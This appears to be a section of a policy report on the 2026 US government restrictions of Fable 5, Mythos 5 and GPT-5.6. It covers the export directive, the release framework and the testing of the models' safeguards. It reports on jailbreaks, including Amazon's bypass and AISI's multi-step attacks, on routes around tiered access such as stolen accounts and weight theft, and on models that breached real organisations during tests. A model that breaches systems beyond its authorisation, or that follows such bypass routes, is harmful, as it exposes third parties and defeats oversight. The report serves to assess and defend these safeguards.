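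Foreign open-weight models are a harder problem. The NSA can download and test Kimi K3, but by then attackers have it too. Moonshot is not required to give US officials 30 days of early access to its next model or to let them choose its first users.

Investigators believe hackers who broke into an unclassified US intelligence system in November may have used ARTEX, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer reportedly developed. The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’* attributes this account to The New York Times. If the investigators are right, no American list of approved customers would have prevented the attack.

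Supporters can reply that early access to American models also helps defend against foreign ones, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. A hospital that fixed its patient-records software with Mythos 5's help would also be safer from attackers using Kimi K3. This argument supports early testing and giving defenders the model quickly. It is a weaker argument for requiring government approval of every customer or banning foreign users, since both can slow repairs while attackers use a model that the US government does not control.

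## How the US government restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In April 2026, before Executive Order 14409, the White House tried to limit who could use a Mythos model by telling Anthropic that it objected. It had no legal order to enforce. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline, and officials were approving OpenAI's customers one at a time.

### The April objection

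Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met White House officials on 17 April. The administration wanted more access to Mythos Preview for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). On 29 April, an unnamed official said the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to the model, Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

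Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access would have brought the total to about 120 companies. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gave security and computing capacity as the reasons for the White House's objection. Each new user adds some risk of misuse. Users also share a limited supply of computers, so officials may have worried about having to wait to use the model for government work.

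Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. But the company had good reason to avoid another dispute, because the Defense Department had declared it a "supply-chain risk" in March. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the declaration followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

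White House officials had probably dropped or softened their objection by early June. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos by then, well above the total the White House had opposed. Anthropic said it was choosing new partners in consultation with the government.

Meanwhile, officials were discussing a more formal arrangement. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that some of them wanted the government to get new models first, without the power to block their release. The Commerce Department also signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order Trump signed on 2 June largely followed this approach.

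### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Several people told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic this launch would be the first test of the new order. But the order was only a week old, and the agencies had until August to write the procedure. Nobody had yet agreed what should happen if officials found a problem after a launch.

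Within days, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

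Export controls restrict which goods and technologies people may send abroad without a licence. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". For example, an American engineer in Texas may need a licence to show a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same office.

The June directive applied this idea to a hosted model. Anthropic had not sent Fable 5's weights to anyone, and foreign users could only send the model requests and read its answers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm warned that requests made through an API, an autonomous agent or a workplace tool with the model built in could count as exports, so companies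 might have to control far more than direct logins.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples is in Ohio and has connected its scheduling software to Fable 5. A Canadian nurse who changes a shift might unknowingly send a request to the model. On Greenberg Traurig's reading, the hospital could be responsible for a deemed export. To prevent one, the hospital would have to know the nationality of every employee and contractor who uses the software, and which of its tools call the model. It would also have to check for tools that automatically switch to a developer's newest model.

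The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would have missed foreign nationals in the United States. The company therefore cut off everyone's access to the restricted models. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

A ban on foreign nationals was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since Americans could use the same technique. The ban worked only because Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from Americans and had to shut the model down for everyone. It also applied to Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted and who had no need to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials may have named both versions because they share weights.

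Officials may have made this choice because they were worried about a particular foreign group. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentioned reported concerns that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak. That would explain the hurry and the focus on foreigners, but the claim relies on anonymous sources.

### What officials asked Anthropic to do

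A senior administration official blamed the directive on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The administration said that officials raised the problem in a series of phone calls on the Friday, that the company dismissed their concerns, and that officials heard Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The official said Anthropic had not been serious enough about a request to fix the problem, given what the two sides had expected before the launch.

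A source close to Anthropic denied almost all of this. The source said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

The accounts differ most on what the officials asked for. The charge of recklessness is fair if they asked Anthropic to fix the flaw and it stalled, but Anthropic had good reason to hesitate if they asked it to withdraw its new flagship within 90 minutes without describing the flaw. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. This supports Anthropic's version of the request, but also suggests that the company refused before the government forced it to comply.

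Both sources were anonymous, and each had a reason to blame the other side while negotiations continued. Anthropic's statement from that evening is better evidence because the company published it within hours and under its own name. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, but that doesn't establish what officials had said on the phone.

### The return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

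Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and the two sides held daily virtual meetings. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, and people familiar with them told Bloomberg that this helped reduce friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". According to Bove, these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, roughly half the number of firms that had Mythos before the directive. Wingrove and Metz noted that the letter did not mention any change to the ban on Fable 5.

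The government restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5. Officials could look at a list of Mythos 5's users and decide whether to trust them. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so officials had to trust its classifiers to clear it.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic restored it first on its own services and promised to bring it back to other companies' cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Many Mythos 5 partners were still waiting for access, and Anthropic said it was continuing to coordinate with the government on readmitting them, both in the US and abroad. The government therefore still had influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the legal restriction ended.

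### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick said that an export licence would no longer be required, and named three things Anthropic had agreed to do. It would look for security risks and deal with them, help to develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments:

- It will give selected government agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards. The agencies can test both before a broad release, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
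- When it finds a serious jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will notify officials quickly and let them test the new safeguards. It will also share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for official testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

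Anthropic said the list combined existing work with new proposals. It had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. It gave no figure for the computing power and did not promise to wait for approval before releasing a model.

However, the promises are less voluntary than the list suggests. Lutnick presented his conditions as part of the agreement to lift the controls, and Anthropic now knows that the Commerce Department can cut off access to its best models in an evening, so it will probably do more than it has formally promised.

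In return, Anthropic asked for binding rules that applied equally to all frontier developers, and for a transparent process for government involvement in releases. Such rules would have limited both Anthropic and the Commerce Department in June. Anthropic also complained that governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

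### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners.

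The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 24 June, Lutnick told Altman he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The next day, Altman told staff that the administration would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited by Cybersecurity Dive.

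The preview opened on 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Altman announced the preview with the words "Bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction covered the flagship, Sol, and the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna.

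A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration was not suddenly becoming stricter. OpenAI's own tests suggested that the model was less dangerous. Sol found the beginnings of exploits in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI placed it below "Critical", the top level of its internal scale for dangerous capabilities.

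The government was applying a stricter standard than OpenAI's, without publishing it. The case for restricting Sol is easy to understand, because officials had just dealt with a jailbreak of a comparable model. The case for restricting Terra and Luna is harder to judge, because they are less powerful than Sol, but according to Quartz (2026), OpenAI placed all three models in its "High" category for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks.

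OpenAI publicly objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from customers and defenders who needed them. The company went along with it because it thought doing so was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

No legally binding order required OpenAI to agree. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shut down the models of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and the Center for American Progress argues that this acted as a threat to every other developer. The threat cannot fully explain why OpenAI agreed, because the company was already working with officials on the release before the shutdown.

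After using 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against its safeguards, OpenAI planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers during the preview. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the models, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Axios reported that the department then approved a broad launch, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model*. Reuters could not verify the Axios report at the time.

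OpenAI announced the launch of GPT-5.6 late on 7 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*) and made it generally available on 9 July. The preview lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had told his staff to expect.

### Who chose the users in July

The dispute over who was choosing customers continued after the preview ended. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models. One source said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner. A source also said that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official denied this and told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

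CNBC's account fits what happened in June, when OpenAI said the government was approving its partners, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Gold Eagle's published tasks concern reports of software flaws, and the claim that it would also control access came from an anonymous source. By October, Anthropic was giving ordinary companies such as Interact Software, which makes internal company websites, access to Mythos 5.1 through a programme with public applications. Officials may still have seen the customers' names, but they were probably not choosing each customer.

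### The August framework

The White House confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework Trump had ordered in June was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported, but the administration did not plan to publish it.

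Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The government's review lasts up to 30 days, during which the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the review.

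Officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. This makes the tests more useful, because safeguards and abilities can change late in development. But it also means a company will learn of an objection when a delay is most damaging, with a launch planned and customers waiting.

The biggest gap concerns the trusted partners who receive a model before the public does. Axios could not establish who they would be or whether they would include foreign governments (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). A hospital that wanted early access would not know whom to ask or what it had to prove. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) set out the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions*.

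### Whether later models went through the same process

Officials approved customers for GPT-5.6 one by one, but there is no public evidence up to December 2026 that they did so for a later model. There is evidence that the government had a lighter role in some releases, and greater involvement is hard to rule out because of the framework's secrecy.

| Release | First users | What is known of the government's role |
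|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | About 20 companies | Officials approved each one, and the Commerce Department reportedly cleared the general release |
| Mythos 5.1, September | US organisations | Anthropic worked with officials on admitting more partners |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | No approval confirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Organisations vetted by Google | Agencies were to test it before its wider release |
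| Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 | Organisations in the companies' own programmes, for the less restricted access | Not established |

GPT-6 Astra is the most surprising case, because OpenAI rated it more dangerous than GPT-5.6. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

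Yet OpenAI planned to offer Astra to paying ChatGPT users within days of its first release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributed an earlier delay to OpenAI's decision to add safety tests. The government may have reviewed Astra privately under the August framework, but if so, it imposed no visible restriction like the one in June.

The signs of government influence are clearer with Mythos 5.1. Access was initially limited to US organisations, which resembles the arrangement after 26 June. This suggests officials had some influence over which countries' organisations could join, but it doesn't show that they checked each American applicant.

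Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes closest to the process in Trump's order because government testing was a step before wider release. Google first gave the model to selected security organisations that it vetted itself through its Fairwind programme, which limits access to approved teams, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that a wider release would follow only after testing with US government agencies and a small group of trusted partners. Google had set no public release date.

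The Commerce Department has not turned the June directive into a general rule for hosted models. On 15 November, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced a rule on remote access to American technology. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as covering advanced chips and servers in foreign data centres, not access to models such as Mythos 5. Developers trying to predict when the department might restrict their models still have little evidence beyond what happened to Anthropic.

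### What the government gained

The government gained a stronger safeguard, more time for testing and a closer relationship with both companies. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CAISI and OpenAI got another 13 days to look for problems in the GPT-5.6 models before the public could use them.

The new classifier's effect on safety is less clear. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought Fable 5 had been well protected before the directive. This supports Anthropic's claim that the shutdown was disproportionate, though the account of CAISI's view is Anthropic's own.

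The government could also have obtained some of these benefits without restricting anyone, because Anthropic already had testing agreements with it and OpenAI had shown officials GPT-5.6 weeks before the launch. The restrictions mainly added urgency, because Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to produce the classifier quickly while its best models were offline, and OpenAI had similar reasons to answer CAISI's questions.

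### What users and companies lost

Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 19 days, after three days on sale. The approved US organisations went without Mythos 5 for 14 days, and other partners, including allied governments, waited longer, as Just Security noted in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. GPT-5.6 reached OpenAI's customers 13 days later than planned, but they lost less because nobody had yet built anything on it.

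The Fable 5 shutdown probably did less damage because the model had been on sale for only a short time. Few customers could have come to depend on it by 12 June, and most could go back to Opus 4.8. A similar ban on a model that had been in use for a year would be much more disruptive. Even for this shutdown, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every tool that might call Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and to record when they suspended access. Companies would still need to do this if they switched to another model.

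After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. This made the model slightly less useful to programmers, at least until Anthropic refined the classifier.

Anthropic did not say how much revenue it lost, and The Next Web described the damage only as customers going elsewhere and competitors gaining ground. The risk of another shutdown may matter more to investors than 19 days of lost sales. Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of $965 billion, and Bove noted that its investors now had to consider that the government could shut off its models whenever it chose.

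## Whether the safeguards keep the versions apart

Tiered release fails if ordinary users can make Fable 5 act like Mythos 5. Anthropic gave its models a set of crashes in an old version of Firefox, with some of its defences removed, and asked for a working exploit. Mythos 5 produced one in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, produced one in 8.8% of attempts. Fable 5's safeguards have to keep the public close to the lower rate, even when a skilled user is trying to reach the higher one.

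### Tests before the launch

Anthropic distinguishes a task-specific jailbreak, which gets the model to do one forbidden task, from a universal jailbreak, which works for most or all forbidden tasks. It worries more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one does not need to start again for each new task. It expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

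Most testers worked on realistic tasks such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if a tester failed, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than the difficulty of the task.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
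| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable-type safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No completed task, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
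| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Harmful answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |

At launch, Anthropic announced that an outside bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to its system card, participants spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 and a slightly different probe. The competition on Fable 5 was much smaller. Participants had no API access, so unlike a criminal with an ordinary API account, they could not automate their attacks heavily or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

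Anthropic's automated attacker could also go back and try again. It completed 73% of the short tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, which is good evidence that the new safeguards are much stronger than the old ones. Anthropic thinks the remaining 5% matters little, because some of the tasks were simple and useful to defenders too.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, got furthest. Within a few hours, its staff developed a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. The unnamed partner had no such success with 30 published jailbreaks. The two results are compatible because a developer can prepare for published jailbreaks but not for newly invented ones, which a capable attacker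 would be more likely to use.

AISI called its results interim and warned against treating the time it needed as a measure of how strong the safeguards were. It was still testing when Fable 5 launched, so Anthropic released the model without knowing whether AISI's method would eventually work on complete attacks. In an earlier report, AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, though the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly. The launch tests fit this trend. They support Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are difficult to break, but also show that experts can make partial progress in a few days.

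### Tests of the later model

In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 resisted an updated version of the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to make the new model reproduce exploits for known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted repair work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows individually. This is a fair defence of the classifiers, which did what Anthropic intended. But an attacker can combine the answers, and a policy that judges each request separately can miss what they add up to.

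An independent comparison also found a large difference between Anthropic's models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence reported that automated attacks on cybersecurity topics succeeded in 0.28% of attempts against Fable 5, 1.17% against Fable 5.1 and 9.24% against Opus 4.8. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer AI model than the one used on Fable 5, which may explain part of the increase between those two. Five other AI models judged the answers, and no person checked them on a large scale. The study did not test the monitoring that might catch a persistent attacker later.

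### What Amazon found

The finding that led to the June shutdown was less alarming than AISI's, at least as outsiders have described it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with senior officials the day before the directive, according to media reports cited by Fortune (2026). It was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the government's request or on its own initiative.

Most public knowledge of the report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quoted. She was well informed but not neutral, since she had signed an open letter against the government's export controls.

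In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied with another request, which she considers ordinary defensive work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

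Anthropic described one of the outputs differently, as code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns, such demonstrations were what worried the company. Both descriptions may be right, because security teams often have to test a repair by attempting the attack it should stop, so the same script can be useful to attackers and defenders.

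Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the single demonstration. Alex Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

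CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Amazon's findings had convinced officials that jailbreaks would soon give the public Fable 5's dangerous abilities. On this reading, it hardly mattered that the first bypass exposed something harmless, because the same weakness might expose something worse.

This is a reasonable worry, but Amazon's report is weak evidence for it unless the method also worked on more dangerous tasks, and none of the public accounts claims that it did. AISI's results, which Anthropic had published three days before the directive, were better evidence because they included some steps of actual attacks.

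During the first talks, Anthropic officials told the administration that the jailbreak did not show a flaw in the safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By the end of June, the company was calling the jailbreak a borderline case and had trained a new classifier against it.

CyberScoop gave the new classifier's block rate as 99.9%, but Anthropic had said only that it was over 99%. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, that falls to about 10%. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. It did not give the number of trials behind its figure or a success rate for variations on the technique.

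Anthropic is the only source for the 99% figure, the detailed results for weaker models, and the account of what CAISI, the US testing centre, thought of the safeguards. Stamos's assessment does support the general point about weaker models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which shows that officials were satisfied but not what CAISI measured.

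### The safety margin

A classifier that blocks only clearly harmful requests will miss some disguised harmful ones. Anthropic therefore sets Fable 5's classifiers to also block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The margin also reduces the damage from weak jailbreaks, because they unlock only the requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution.

On 30 June, Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were of this minor kind. That fits the public accounts of Amazon's report. It is harder to reconcile with AISI's interim results, because AISI described getting answers about exploitation and several steps of malicious activity.

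The safeguards' margin for safety means they also block some harmless requests. The figure given at launch, fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, includes both correct blocks and mistakes. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless programming requests the new classifier flagged in July. Some security professionals had already complained that the original safeguards blocked routine defensive work. Fable 5.1 makes fewer of these mistakes than Fable 5 did at launch, but it still interrupts users more often than Opus 5.

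Even a very good classifier will mostly interrupt honest people, because malicious users are rare. Suppose that people open 1,000,000 sessions and 100 of them are malicious. The classifiers flag 50,000 sessions, including 99 of the malicious ones. Then

share of flagged sessions that are malicious = 99 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 0.2%

The classifiers miss only one malicious session, but they also flag 49,901 honest ones. These numbers are assumed, but they show why a developer should not treat a flag as proof of bad intent. Closing every flagged account would punish about 500 honest users for each malicious one. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model does much less harm when the classifiers are wrong.

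If Anthropic narrowed the margin so that the classifiers flagged only 10,000 sessions and caught 90 of the malicious ones, about 40,000 fewer honest sessions would be flagged. Nine more malicious sessions would get through, or one for roughly every 4,400 honest sessions spared. The change would be worthwhile if most malicious sessions achieve little, but not if a single one could shut down a hospital. It also depends on how much an interruption disrupts the user's work. A programmer may barely notice that an answer came from Opus 4.8, while a security analyst responding to a break-in may lose an hour.

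The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the interruptions by arguing that nobody was going to offer the public Mythos 5, so people who dislike falling back to Opus in 5% of cases would otherwise have had Opus all the time. The argument is convincing for most customers, who get a better model for nearly all their work. It is much weaker for defenders whose work falls mainly inside the blocked area, since they pay Fable's higher price for Opus's answers.

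Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix what Amazon found and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the specific technique, if its figure is right, but the fix also weakened the model for defenders, as she had predicted. In a later article, Luta Security called for less "trigger-happy" guardrails and for broad access for defenders as soon as possible.

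### Scoring a jailbreak

People often disagree about whether a jailbreak is serious because they have no common definition. Within days of the launch, Anthropic disputed another claim that someone had broken Fable 5's safeguards. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* pointed out that the two sides in such disputes usually measure different things.

In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, the standard it was developing with other companies. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Suppose a researcher spends months finding a way to make Fable 5 write an expert-level exploit for one flaw in a hospital's patient-records software. The method needs skilled prompting and many retries, and the researcher tells only Anthropic.

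| What it measures | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 4 | The exploit matches an expert's work, and misuse could be severe |
| Breadth: how many targets or tasks it works on | 0 | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort an attack then takes | 1 | It needs skill and many retries |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it | 0 | It took months of specialist work, and the finder kept it secret |

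Anthropic adds up the scores and converts the total, here 5, into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise but not lower the result, for example if one exploit is dangerous enough to matter by itself. If the researcher posted the method online, discoverability would rise to its maximum even though the model had not changed.

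If a widely available model could write the same exploit, the capability gain would be 0 and the scoring would stop at CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak was. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that found it before anyone else would have been severe, but one that found it today would add no capability because every scanner already detects it.

Under this rule, Amazon's finding would probably score only CJS-0 on Anthropic's proposed scale, provided Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, even though the finding caused the company's shutdown. The rule is sensible, since blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere achieves little. But the score depends on which other models the assessor tests, and the developer has an obvious interest in a low score.

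Anthropic invited researchers to report possible jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. By September, it was using the four measures in its own safety testing. It reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, which does not rule out jailbreaks at the high level, one step below. This is evidence only that Anthropic uses the scale. Other developers and governments would have to adopt it for it to become a shared standard.

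### Other ways to reach the restricted version

An attacker could bypass Fable 5's classifiers and reach Mythos 5 by stealing the account of an employee at an approved organisation. Employees might also misuse the model themselves. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an intruder use its access. With 40 organisations, about the number that had Mythos in early May, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. With 200, about the number in early June, it is 87%.

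The 1% is a guess, and good sign-in security could make the real figure much lower. But whatever the figure, a longer list carries more risk, even if every organisation on it is honest. An intruder who reaches the restricted version also needs less skill than one who has to jailbreak the public version. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, so an intruder might claim to have permission for an attack.

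Anthropic can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, though the intruder keeps any exploits the model has already written. Distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Fable 5's answers, is harder to undo. The competitor should get few answers about hacking, but its model might still pick up general programming skill, which is also useful for hacking, and Anthropic cannot monitor that model.

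Theft of the weights would end the separation completely, because both versions use the same model and the thief would have it without the classifiers. Better jailbreak defences would not prevent such a theft.

Vetting users also does not stop a model from doing things nobody approved. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Stricter checks on the testers' identities would not have prevented the breaches. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour "very low", but in August it raised the rating to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

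### Evidence that would settle the question

Because Anthropic built its launch tests from tasks that older models could complete, they show whether a tester got past the classifiers. They do not show whether the tester then had the full abilities of Mythos 5. Skilled attackers could find out by repeating the Firefox test on Fable 5 with its safeguards on. If they got a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts, they would have done no better than with Opus 4.8. If they reached 88.4%, the tiers would offer no protection against people like them. At 25%, they would have recovered about a fifth of the difference:

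(25 − 8.8) ÷ (88.4 − 8.8) ≈ 0.20

The attackers would need API access, permission to start again after a block, and several weeks. A body that Anthropic does not pay should choose the attackers and publish the result. AISI and CAISI have already done some of this work, so publishing AISI's final findings and CAISI's measurements would be a good start. The biology safeguards need a separate test, because the bug bounty and the outside red teams concentrated on hacking.

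A laboratory test cannot measure the risk from stolen accounts or dishonest employees. Assessing that risk would require Anthropic and OpenAI to publish how often they find intruders or misuse in their restricted programmes, and how they look for them. A low number would be reassuring only if outsiders had also checked the monitoring, for instance by secretly staging a few break-ins and counting how many the company noticed.

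## How long restriction keeps a capability scarce

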